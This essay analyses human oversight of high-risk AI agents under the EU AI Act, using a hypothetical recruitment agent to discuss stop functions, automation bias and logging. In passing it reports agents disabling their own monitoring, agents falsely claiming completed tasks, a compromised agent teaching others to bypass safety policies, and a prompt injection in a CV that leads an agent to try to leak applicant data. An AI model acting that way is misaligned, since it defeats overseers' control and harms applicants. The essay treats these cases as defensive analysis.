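Suppose the recruitment agent has no hold and has sent rejections to 200 of the day's 500 applicants. The recruiter then notices that the agent is misreading a professional licence and turning away people who have one, and presses stop before the other 300 applicants have heard anything.

Ending the program at that moment doesn't produce a safe state. Rejections may still be waiting on a mail server. The database may list someone as rejected who never got the e-mail, or someone as undecided whose e-mail was already sent. If the agent restarts overnight and begins the batch again, 200 people may receive a second rejection.

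Stopping can also do harm by itself. If recruiters carry on with the 300 remaining applicants and handle the licence correctly, they may fill the interview slots before anyone rechecks the first 200. An applicant's chances would then depend on their place in the batch. The 300 may also wait for weeks if nobody at the employer knows that the agent has left them undecided.

A safe state for this agent would therefore have to meet these conditions:

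- no further message, booking or database change leaves the agent or any queue it has filled;
- the open interview slots stay open;
- the record for each of the 500 applicants matches what has actually happened to them;
- a named person knows about the halt and has a date by which the 300 must get an answer;
- the agent stays off until a person restarts it.

Machine safety rules offer a useful parallel for the queues and the restart. SIST's *Safety of machinery* (2018), the Slovenian edition of a European standard on preventing unexpected start-up, covers stored energy as well as the power supply, because a compressed spring can move a machine after someone has switched it off. Rejections waiting in the office agent's outbox can likewise go out after someone has stopped the agent. Even the one-day hold becomes a hazard if the stop command halts the agent but not the timer that releases the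 e-mails, because the rejections then go out the next day, when everyone believes the system is off.

When a hold stops the agent properly, the same incident does almost no harm, because the 200 rejections are still in the outbox, the slots are still free, and the recruiter can delete the whole batch. But without the agent, the recruiter has to review the 200 rejections (ten hours at three minutes each) and decide 300 applications by hand (another 15 hours). A recruiter who knows that pressing the button will create 25 hours of work may hesitate. A provider can make the decision easier by offering a pause, which freezes everything for half an hour while the recruiter checks whether the problem is real.

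Providers also have to decide when the agent halts. Closing an application, sending the e-mail and releasing the slot belong together, so it is better to finish those steps for the current applicant than to stop in the middle, even if one more person is rejected. Finishing matters even more for an agent that controls a power grid and has opened one switch but not yet closed another. However, if the agent is sending out personal data, every additional step does damage, so it should stop at once. A single stop button can handle both kinds of case well only if the provider has worked out beforehand which groups of steps the agent may finish.

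### Work that the agent has handed on

The problem grows if the agent has passed part of its work to others. For example, it might ask a second agent to arrange interviews and an outside company to check references. Stopping the recruitment agent doesn't stop either of them. The second agent may go on inviting people, and the company may phone an applicant's current employer, who didn't know she was looking for a new job.

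To prepare for this, a provider can have the agent keep a list of everything it has handed on and send the stop command to every recipient on the list. The provider can also give each recipient a permission that expires after a few minutes unless the main system renews it, so that a receiving agent would stop even if the command never reached it. Both measures are proposals, and neither is enough when an outside company has already accepted a job and offers no way to cancel it. In that case, the provider should treat the handover as the irreversible step and place the delay or the approval before it.

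The other agent's message that it has stopped doesn't prove that it has. Nannini and colleagues cite red-team tests, in which researchers attacked working agents to find their weaknesses. Agents reported that they had completed a task when the state of the underlying system showed otherwise. The recruiter therefore needs to confirm the stop in the calendar and the mail log. The red-team researchers also saw one compromised agent teach others to bypass safety policies, so stopping the agent in which a fault first appeared may leave the same fault in others.

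It is debatable whether Article 14(4)(e) covers orders the agent has already sent to an outside company's service. The article requires that "the system" come to a halt, and the outside service is not obviously part of the provider's system. But the system must halt in a safe state, and a state in which the agent's orders go on causing harm is hard to call safe. A provider can at least choose services that accept cancellations.

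### Why the stop function belongs outside the model

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents running on its models had weakened their own monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). An agent that can switch off its monitoring could also interfere with a stop function it can access.

The simplest stop function is a message telling the model to stop. The model processes this message as text alongside its task and other instructions, so it may put finishing the batch first. Nannini and colleagues add that training can make this more likely. A model may learn from examples of people and organisations evading oversight, or its developers may have unintentionally rewarded it for evading it. This is another reason for the external limits they recommend. VDE also expects providers to build in constraints that the system can't override.

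A stop function outside the model works without the model's cooperation. It withdraws the agent's credentials, closes its connections, freezes its outbox and ends its processes. The agent must not have access to the program that does this. This rules out some convenient arrangements, such as giving an IT agent administrator rights over every server, because the agent could then change the server that is supposed to stop it. Clause 5.7 will probably overlap with the cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, on this point.

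A disadvantage of external control is that the model may hold the only record of which tasks are half finished. Stopping it abruptly can then leave the recruiter with no overview of the 500 applicants. An ordinary program can prevent this by recording each step as it happens, so that people can clean up afterwards without relying on the model's account.

### What a test could measure

Intervention functions are probably the easiest part of Article 14 to test. Tests of reversal can build on Waghmare and Sufi, who checked whether an undo restored the earlier state and preserved later work. The other measures in the table are proposals.

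| Function | Possible measure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Disregard | Share of dismissed outputs that have no effect outside the system | Proposal |
| Override | Share of the overseer's decisions still in force at the end of the run | Proposal |
| Reverse | Whether the earlier state returns and other people's later work survives | Waghmare and Sufi's experiments |
| Reverse | Share of all the actions in a run that the overseer can undo | Proposal, building on those experiments |
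| Safe state transition | Time to halt; actions completed after the stop command; match between records and reality | Proposal |

The measure for overriding covers a failure specific to agents. If the recruiter moves an applicant to the shortlist, an agent that adjusts its plan as it works may rank everyone again an hour later and take her off the list.

Time to halt should be measured from the command to the last effect outside the system. Suppose the agent hands all 500 rejections to a mail server that sends two a second, and the recruiter presses stop after 200 have gone. The agent's program ends within a second, but the server takes another two and a half minutes to send the other 300. A test that timed only the program would record a halt within a second. Counting the actions completed after the command would reveal the 300 late emails. The calculation of the reaction timeframe should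 also use the full two and a half minutes as the time a command takes to have effect.

The share of actions undone can also mislead. The recruiter might reopen all 200 applications with one command but be unable to recall any of the e-mails. The score would then be 100% for the database and 0% for the e-mails, and an average of 50% would describe neither. It would be better to report the share for each kind of action and to list separately the actions that nobody can undo, because the provider needs a delay or an approval for these.

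A single successful stop proves little, because the result depends on what the agent was doing at that moment. An assessor could stop test runs at random points and check the conditions for a safe state each time. If 60 stops all succeed, the assessor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 stops without a failure. This is practical for an office agent in a test environment, but much less so for a system that controls machinery.

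The assessor could check whether the stop function depends on the model by replacing the model with a simple script that ignores every instruction and keeps trying to send e-mails. If the e-mails still stop on command, the function works even when the model doesn't follow instructions. This test takes little effort and gives the same result each time, unlike prompting the real model to ignore a stop command.

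## Whether the human overseer can do the task

A recruiter has to notice that something is wrong before using a stop function, so a function that passes every test can still go unused. Points (a) to (c) of Article 14(4) deal with this earlier stage. They concern understanding the system, automation bias and interpreting the output.

Under point (a), the recruiter overseeing the recruitment agent should know, for example, that the agent often misreads foreign degrees and what share of applicants it normally rejects. Under point (c), a recruiter who sees a score of 62 has to know whether it is a probability, a rank or a sum of points, and which parts of the CV produced it. A provider can supply all of this information, but point (b) is harder to satisfy because it concerns the recruiter's own thinking habits.

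### Being aware of a bias and being free of it

According to *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025), Article 14 seems to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In an earlier opinion, the European Parliament had called for training and safeguards "in order to overcome such automation bias". The final text requires only awareness of the bias, so a provider could argue that a page in the manual and a notice on the screen are enough. The provider doesn't have to show that recruiters who have read the notice rely on the agent any less.

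Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias occurs at the deployer and that the system's design is only one of its causes. Motivation and the organisation of work also contribute, and the provider controls neither. But the Act places the duty concerning awareness of the bias on the provider alone, so nobody has a specific duty to address those other causes. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore question whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. They also want harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on it.

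Clause 5.5 of prEN 18229-3 may go further than the Act. DIN's contents list shows two sub-headings under it, "Awareness of automation bias" and "Testing for automation bias". Article 14 covers awareness but doesn't mention testing. Both subsections and the next clause start on page 21, so the draft is unlikely to contain a detailed test procedure.

The second heading could mean testing whether overseers know about the bias, but it more naturally means testing how much they over-rely on the system. Because a harmonised standard has to concern the product, the provider would probably test the agent's interface on representative users. It might, for instance, compare two versions of the recruiter's screen and keep the one on which people miss fewer errors. Unlike a notice on the screen, such a test would produce evidence about people's behaviour. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for validating agents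 in drug development, already treats human review as a control whose timing, effectiveness and failures need direct evaluation.

Clause 5.6 covers "output interpretation support" and training material for designated persons. An assessor can check whether the provider has written the material and whether it explains the score. The employer decides whether the recruiter gets time to study it.

### What a test of automation bias would have to measure

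When a system gives advice, researchers can measure automation bias fairly precisely by counting the cases in which a person first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of computer-assisted pathology, describes this method. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which compares the United States Military Academy with the general public, found switches to incorrect advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other.

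This method covers errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, but not errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gave no prompt. For agents, omission is probably the bigger problem. A recruiter who oversees the agent usually doesn't judge an applicant before the agent does, and the typical mistake is to let a wrongful rejection stand because no alert appeared. If JTC 21 borrowed its test from research on advice, a provider could pass it without measuring this mistake.

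A test also needs a correct answer to compare the overseer's decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that one exists for many oversight decisions, and reasonable recruiters disagree about who deserves an interview. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) also counts automation bias and the overseer's understanding among the requirements that are hard to turn into testable standards. Planting obvious errors avoids part of this problem, since nobody disputes that it is wrong to reject a qualified applicant for lacking a licence she has. But a provider learns little from such errors about how the overseer handles borderline cases.

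### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that an overseer is effective only if four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** The overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A recruiter with a broken stop button, or whose objections the employer ignores as a matter of course, doesn't have it.
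- **Epistemic access.** The overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary.
- **Self-control.** The overseer can decide on an action and carry it out, which includes keeping their attention on the task. Watching a fleet of self-driving cars may be so dull that any normal person's mind wanders.
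- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer wants to reduce the risk.

Points (d) and (e) of Article 14(4) give the overseer causal power, and points (a) and (c) give them epistemic access. Point (b) helps a little with self-control. Article 26 adds requirements for competence, training, authority and support. Neither article mentions the overseer's intentions, so a recruiter whose bonus depends on filling posts quickly could meet the requirements of both and still have an incentive not to check the system's output closely.

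According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions together also make a person morally responsible, so an employer can't fairly blame a recruiter who lacked one of them. The conditions seem to affect each other. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash. A recruiter who can only click "confirm" may likewise stop trying to understand the cases.

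The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, built on these conditions in its briefing *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (September 2025). It examined twelve common assumptions about oversight and found them too optimistic. Two are about the technology: that a system will stay within the conditions its designers foresaw, and that it will hand unusual cases to a person. Seven are about how people and systems work together, including that automation does not affect human judgement, that operators have the authority and tools to override the system, and that explanations improve oversight. The last three are that operators know what to do, can do it, and have fitting intentions.

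The recruitment agent's alert for doubtful rejections depends on the assumption about unusual cases, because it works only if the software can identify which ones are doubtful. If the agent misreads a professional licence and rates its reading as certain, it raises no alert.

### Approving without looking

The best data on how people oversee agents comes from programming. Coding agents are normally outside the high-risk class, but some ask for approval so often that their makers can measure how people respond. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked users for approval before running a command or changing a file. This led to what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

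Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so this rate alone doesn't show whether users would catch a dangerous one. Anthropic therefore had a research vendor hire 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

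The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and the 13.6% may well be too low for people who care about the code. Anthropic also published the results to justify a change to its product. But the stakes were just as low at the start of a session, so low stakes don't explain the fall from 17% to 5%, which is more likely due to habit or fatigue.

Many users avoid at least some permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets certain commands through without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. According to the technology news site The Decoder, an earlier Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users automatically approve everything in about 20% of sessions, and that the share grows with experience.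 The study also found that experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

These two trends are compatible because experienced users stop approving each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. This moves them from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop oversight. It is unclear whether they oversee the agent better, since they may interrupt more because they give it harder tasks.

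People also let errors pass because correcting them is a nuisance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. The provider can control how much effort a correction takes. If confirming a rejection takes one click and overriding it takes a form with six fields, the interface biases the overseer towards confirming it.

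### Checking without finding the error

In another experiment, most overseers did check the agent's work, and most still missed the errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to each complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that the automatic checks did not catch. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions.

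In one task, the agent wrote code to add up a customer's charges, but the code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the defect, because the balance should then be zero, but rerunning the supplied example would not. The researchers traced how far participants got with each of the 71 silent defects for which they had a result.

| How far the participant got | Silent defects |
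|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Made further checks, but only general ones | 23 |
| Tested a relevant risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

Participants missed or failed to fix 43 defects. In 33 of those cases, they looked but did not find the error or did not understand what they saw, and in six they did not look any further. In 34 of the 43 cases, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. An employer therefore learns little from asking recruiters whether they feel in control of the agent.

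Knowledge of the subject helped. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. If this carries over to recruitment, an employer should choose an overseer who knows the jobs on offer over one who knows the software.

Participants also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the defect, against 5.8 minutes where they didn't. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair code. Still, if a provider plans three minutes for each alert because recruiters usually take that long, it may be relying on the time taken by checks that miss the problem. The earlier workload figures also assumed that the recruiter judges every alert correctly, but misjudging half of the real alerts would do as much harm as leaving half of the alerts unread.

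The tasks were small, and their planted errors varied greatly in difficulty. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another, so the overall rate of 39% is a poor guide to other kinds of work. The breakdown by stage is more useful because it shows how much can go wrong after a person has decided to check.

### A warning that did not prevent discrimination

The most relevant experiment for the recruitment agent comes from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each made twelve choices between pairs of applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a trust game, and the professionals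 earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

One group decided without AI. A second received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The third used a "generic" AI that took both into account and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers told this group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The warning did not visibly affect participants' trust in the system, since they followed the generic AI as readily as others followed the fair one. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women. Those using the fair AI showed no such preference, and those using the generic AI discriminated against women. The generic AI also put Italian applicants at a disadvantage. EU Policy Lab (2025), a Commission unit, concluded in its summary that human oversight alone is "insufficient to prevent discrimination".

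This is awkward for point (b), because telling people about a system's faults is close to what the Act requires. It is also awkward for clause 5.5.2. Even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, although following the AI would have earned most of them more money. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore diagnose algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. These overseers might have passed a test that looked only for excessive trust while their decisions were becoming less fair to women, because even a weak influence can have this effect if it pushes many decisions in the same direction.

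The heading of clause 5.5, "Automation bias and human factors", leaves room for a broader test. For a recruitment agent, it would make sense to compare outcomes for different groups with and without the overseer, since the overseer may add bias. In the experiment, German and Italian professionals each preferred applicants of their own nationality.

### Seeing the problem and not acting

An overseer may also know that a decision is wrong and still let it stand. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment offices used software that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the result on screen, but the Supervisor's briefing describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear rules on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides, so advisers lacked the authority to use the control.

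From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax and welfare records and sent people demands to repay supposed overpayments. Staff were responsible for reviewing the demands, but many processed them without a proper review because their performance targets rewarded volume. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the staff had power and knowledge but not fitting intentions, and management had shaped those intentions.

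Gaudeul and colleagues found milder signs of the same thing when they interviewed 13 of their participants. These professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, and put its interests before their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. A provider can write such guidance, but recruiters will follow it only if their employer wants them to.

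The choice of overseer also matters. McClune (2026) observes in an opinion piece, *AI's human in the loop means you*, that many companies give the role to someone who already works there. An experienced recruiter can be a reasonable choice, but not if they keep all their previous duties.

The table sets these failures beside the draft's headings. Which clause bears on which failure is an inference from the headings alone.

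| Failure | Relevant headings in prEN 18229-3 | What depends on the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Not looking | Overload (5.2.5); automation bias (5.5) | Other duties, breaks, length of shifts |
| Looking without understanding | Testing for automation bias (5.5.2); interpretation and training material (5.6) | The recruiter's expertise; time to train |
| Understanding without authority | Intervention functions (5.7), but only the controls | Permission to override; targets and bonuses |
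| Understanding without time | Reaction timeframe (5.2.2); overload (5.2.5); review of assignments (5.2.6) | Number of recruiters |

The draft is most useful for the second failure and least useful for the third. None of its headings covers incentives, and under the Commission's criteria for harmonised standards, such a heading could do little to change them.

### Asking less often and asking better questions

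Supporters of human oversight can reply that most of this evidence concerns badly designed oversight. The users who approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests reject 39% of the plans it presents. People seem to take a question more seriously when it comes rarely and concerns something they care about. A recruiter could similarly approve the agent's criteria before a run and then review only flagged rejections.

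The comparison has a weakness, because a user may reject a plan just to get a different feature, without having noticed any danger. Approving a plan is also different from approving what the agent then does, since an agent can misread a licence even when the plan sets sensible criteria. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to its later actions.

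Better interfaces can help too. That paper proposes, among other things, that overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's and receive related actions in one batch instead of one request at a time. It also suggests planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, much as AESIA's forced-error mode does. The paper acknowledges that users may dislike systems that make them think harder.

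Dissanayake and colleagues offer some evidence that feedback helps people fix defects. Halfway through the experiment, they showed participants how their solutions had fared. The share of silent defects that participants fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, though practice may explain part of the gain. Visible failures seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed half the silent defects that came straight after a task in which the automatic checks had failed, but only one of eleven when a correct task came in between. That last group had just six people, so this result is only suggestive. If it holds, a single training day at the start isn't enough, and an overseer needs regular reminders that the agent makes mistakes.

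Explanations are a less certain remedy. The Supervisor's briefing reports a study of 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants with the help of computer recommendations. When a recommendation was wrong and came with a simple, easily readable explanation, the clinicians chose significantly worse treatments. A provider that adds explanations under clause 5.6.1 should therefore test them on wrong outputs as well as right ones.

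### Letting an AI system do the checking

AI-assisted review is the remedy with the strongest evidence. In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many Claude Code users. In this mode a classifier, a program that sorts actions into safe and risky ones, reviews each action instead of the user. In the experiment with the paid testers, the classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%, and it did no worse in long sessions than in short ones. Among real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of that difference may come from the kind of work they did.

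Article 14 lets a provider build an automatic check into the agent as one of its oversight measures, so that fewer cases reach a person. It doesn't require a recruiter to approve everything by hand, and a rule that did would be hard to defend when an automatic check catches six times as much. But natural persons must still be able to oversee the system effectively, and the check is part of that system, so the recruiter has to understand the check's limits too.

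The same experiment shows that a person may add little to such a check. The classifier let 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands through, and the testers had refused only six of those, or about 5%. Using both would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw only the few remaining doubtful cases might be more alert than these testers, or might trust the check and look less carefully.

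Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for safety, tested the check with artificial examples designed to get past it, and it still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had improved it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. In recruitment, the worst case would be a reviewing model that makes the same mistakes as the agent. If both undervalue applicants who took a career break, the reviewing model won't raise an alert, and the recruiter will see two systems in agreement.

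Overseers may also have AI do their work without permission. McClune recounts a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI had lost their jobs because they used AI to do the grading. An employer whose overseers do this believes a person is checking the AI's output when a second AI system is checking it.

Finally, a recruiter who sees only what the check passes on gets less practice. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote in 1983 that the more a system does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies her point to agents and recommends that overseers regularly do the underlying work without AI. Each week, the recruiter might judge 50 applications before seeing the agent's ranking. The provider can build a mode that hides the ranking until the recruiter has decided, but the employer has to pay for the time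 this takes.

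## The records and risk files that show oversight works

An assessor can test whether the stop button halts the recruitment agent, but can't spend a year watching the employer's recruiter oversee it. Most of the evidence about oversight therefore comes from the provider's risk file, test reports and quality system procedures, and from the agent's logs. For nearly all of this, the oversight standard depends on other standards, which cover risk management, logging (in two documents), cybersecurity and quality management.

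| Subject | Document | What it contributes to oversight | AI Act standards that it makes binding by reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | The reasons for each oversight measure, and the risk that remains | prEN 18229-1 |
| Logging duties | prEN 18229-1 | The events that a system must record | prEN 18228, EN 18286, ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Log format | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | The contents of a log entry | None |
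| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Protection against attackers | None |
| Quality management | EN 18286 | The provider's procedures for tests, changes and incidents | None in the October 2025 draft |

Only EN 18286 is finished. iTeh Standards offers free previews of the four drafts, which end at the definitions or shortly after, so only the headings of later clauses are free to read. According to the trade union confederation ETUC, a technical report will explain how the standards fit together.

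### Oversight within the hierarchy of risk control

CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management*, the May 2026 draft of prEN 18228, sets out a process of risk analysis, evaluation, testing and control, followed by a judgement on the risk that remains. The resulting records make up the risk management file. An assessor should find in it the provider's reasons for choosing a one-day hold over approval of every rejection.

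The draft has a clause on the hierarchy of risk control, which VDE's *Risk Management for High-risk AI Systems* (2026) describes as three stages: inherently safe design, then protective measures, and only as a last resort user information and training. VDE believes that Article 9 of the Act, on risk management, sets no such priority. That is debatable, because Article 9 already puts design first by reserving mitigation measures for risks that the provider cannot eliminate.

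Human oversight doesn't belong to a single stage. Take the risk that the recruitment agent e-mails one applicant's data to another:

| Stage | Possible measure | What the recruiter has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | An ordinary program fills in a fixed template and takes the recipient from the application record | Nothing |
| Protective measures | An outbox holds each message, and an alert marks any that mentions a second applicant | Judge the alert in time |
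| Information and training | The manual tells the recruiter to check all recipients | Notice the error unprompted |

The recruiter's task gets harder at each stage, and the experiments on overseers show how often people fail at it. A provider should therefore start with safe design rather than a line in the manual. Even with a safe design, the provider must still comply with Article 14, which applies to every high-risk system.

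### How much risk is acceptable

The draft contains no acceptable risk levels, and providers must set objective criteria themselves. CEN-CENELEC defines acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society", so the provider of a recruitment agent must work out what risk of wrongly rejecting job applicants society accepts.

In the earlier calculation, two wrongful rejections a day remained after the recruiter had handled every alert. That is 0.4% of the 500 daily applications, a fifth of the agent's original errors, or about 500 people in a year of 250 working days. All three figures are correct, so a provider could pick whichever looks best. A criterion therefore limits the provider only if it sets both the number and the unit before the test. Suppose this provider allows at most three wrongful rejections a day.

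Providers don't have complete freedom. The headings cover criteria for individual risks and for the overall residual risk, since several tolerable risks can add up to an intolerable one. An annex covers criteria for interference with fundamental rights. Under the definitions, interference with a right requires no damage, so the provider can't ignore an unauthorised look at an applicant's health record just because it had no consequences. People who depend on a system's decisions for their livelihood can count as a vulnerable group, which would include many applicants. CEN-CENELEC mentions job loss as one possible cause of vulnerability.

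CEN-CENELEC describes consultation as useful for setting the criteria. In an example that matches this case, the October 2025 draft on quality management describes it as "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about a system that recruits or manages workers, but the clause itself only recommends that providers consider consultation. Rejected applicants have no works council, so the provider would have to find someone to speak for them, such as an organisation for job seekers.

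It makes sense to leave the levels to providers, because no single number could suit both recruitment and a power grid. But this also means that two recruitment agents with very different error rates could both follow the standard.

### Testing and residual risk

The draft's testing clause has headings for the test plan, tests in real-world conditions and reports. The test plan belongs in the risk management file. CEN-CENELEC's definitions list a user guide among the things a provider can test and a usability study among the possible purposes of a real-world test, which is promising for human oversight. A provider could therefore test the recruiter's manual and screen on working recruiters under the same clause that covers its software tests, but it isn't clear from the headings whether it has to.

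VDE explains that the provider may place the system on the market only if the overall residual risk is acceptable. The provider documents this risk and describes it in the instructions for use. A candid provider of the recruitment agent would use those instructions to tell the employer to expect about two wrongful rejections a day, even if the recruiter handles every alert correctly.

The risk management draft still cites prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, under its old title, "Logging, transparency and human oversight", instead of prEN 18229-3. JTC 21 finalised the draft in December 2025, according to ETUC, before it split the combined text, which probably explains the mistake. A provider who follows the reference literally would look for oversight requirements in a logging standard. DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives 11 September to 11 November 2026 as the period for the German public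 enquiry, and JTC 21 can correct the reference when it deals with the comments.

### What an agent has to record

The opening clauses of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* require a system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life cycle. The logs are meant to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support monitoring after it goes on the market, and let the deployer follow its operation. Additional rules apply to biometric identification.

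An event is a change of state or circumstances. CEN-CENELEC expressly includes an expected change that doesn't happen, which is useful for oversight because many oversight failures are omissions. If an alert appears and no recruiter opens it, the system can record that as an event.

One heading concerns events that indicate a potential substantial modification, an unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose and so calls for a new assessment. For an agent, likely candidates are:

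- a call to a tool that the assessed version did not have;
- a new permission, such as sending e-mails without the hold;
- a new version of the underlying model;
- a change in the employer's standing instructions that gives the agent a different task;
- a shift in the agent's decisions as its memory grows.

None of these proves a substantial modification, but the entry gives the provider a reason to check. Without it, the provider may never learn that an employer has started using the agent for staff appraisals.

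The draft's concept of traceability also focuses on the system. The logs must let an authority or the provider reconstruct enough to verify that the system matched the marketed version and stayed within its intended purpose. An assessor can learn little about the recruiter from that check. The only public heading that mentions the people who review results is in the part on biometric identification.

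CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European version of an international draft, covers them more fully. It has a heading for logging triggered by human oversight and gives a user override as an example of an event. A log entry can consist of a time, a source, an event code, the recorded content and a severity level. The logging functions must also let people trace connections between events where this is necessary to manage risk and technically feasible. An agent's provider could do this by giving every entry in a run the same run number.

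The provider chooses which events to log based on risk and justifies its criteria in the technical documentation. It must also document how people interact with the system and what happens if logging fails, for example because the memory is full. If an agent keeps acting without a log, nobody can reconstruct what it did, so it would be safer to make it pause.

### One run of the recruitment agent

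The following invented log covers four of the day's 500 applications and uses application numbers instead of names. Every entry would also include the same run number.

| Time | Source | Event | Permission used | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tue 09:00:00 | Recruiter | Instruction | Start a run | Rank 500 applications; reject those below 60 points; agent version 3.2 |
| 09:00:05 | Database | Tool call | Read applications | Agent opens 217 |
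| 09:00:08 | Agent | Intermediate result | None | 217: foreign engineering degree read as "no degree"; 41 points |
| 09:00:09 | Outbox | Tool call | Write to outbox | 217: rejection on hold until Wed 09:00 |
| 09:00:09 | Alert program | Alert, medium | None | 217: reading of degree uncertain |
| 09:02:40 | Database | Tool call | Read applications | Agent opens 305 |
| 09:02:44 | Permission program | Refused tool call | Send e-mail: not granted | Agent tries to send the applicant list to an outside address |
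| 09:02:44 | Alert program | Alert, high | None | 305: possible hidden instructions in CV |
| 09:03:10 | Recruiter | Intervention | Remove from batch | 305: taken out for manual handling |
| 09:04:30 | Alert program | Alert, medium | None | 388 and 431: rejections on hold; work history unclear |
| 11:42:10 | Recruiter | Alert opened | Read alerts | 217: CV stays closed |
| 11:42:19 | Recruiter | Decision | Confirm rejection | 217: rejection confirmed |
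| 11:43:00 | Recruiter | Alert opened | Read alerts and applications | 388: recruiter opens CV |
| 11:47:20 | Recruiter | Override | Change ranking | 388: moved to shortlist |
| Wed 09:00:00 | Outbox | Expected event missing | None | 431: no decision; rejection stays on hold |
| Wed 09:00:01 | Mail program | E-mail sent | Send from outbox | 217: rejection |
| Wed 09:00:02 | Mail program | E-mail sent | Send from outbox | 388: invitation |

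A log of final outputs would contain only the last two lines. Applications 305 and 431 would be missing because neither led to an e-mail. The provider wouldn't learn that the agent had tried to leak the applicant list, and the employer wouldn't see that someone was still waiting for an answer. The entry for application 388 would be misleading because the invitation would look like the agent's own good decision, so the recruiter's correction would make the agent seem more accurate than it is.

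The provider can also use the full log to check its assumptions about the reaction timeframe. The alert on application 217 waited two hours and 42 minutes, which is harmless given the one-day hold. The recruiter then took nine seconds to judge it, although the provider had planned for three minutes.

The database, the permission program and the outbox all record what the agent did. These entries are more trustworthy than the intermediate result, which comes from the agent itself, because a model's account of its own reasoning may be wrong. If the two conflict, the assessor should rely on the tool calls.

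At eight entries per application, one agent logs 4,000 entries a day, more than anyone will read. The provider therefore needs to supply searches, such as one that lists every rejection a recruiter confirmed in under ten seconds with the CV closed. Running that search would also mean monitoring an employee's work very closely. Under the draft, an organisation must identify its privacy requirements and take into account the different purposes for which people use the logs. A provider that wants to improve its alerts, for example, needs to know that a confirmation took nine seconds, but not the recruiter's name.

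### Permissions outside the model

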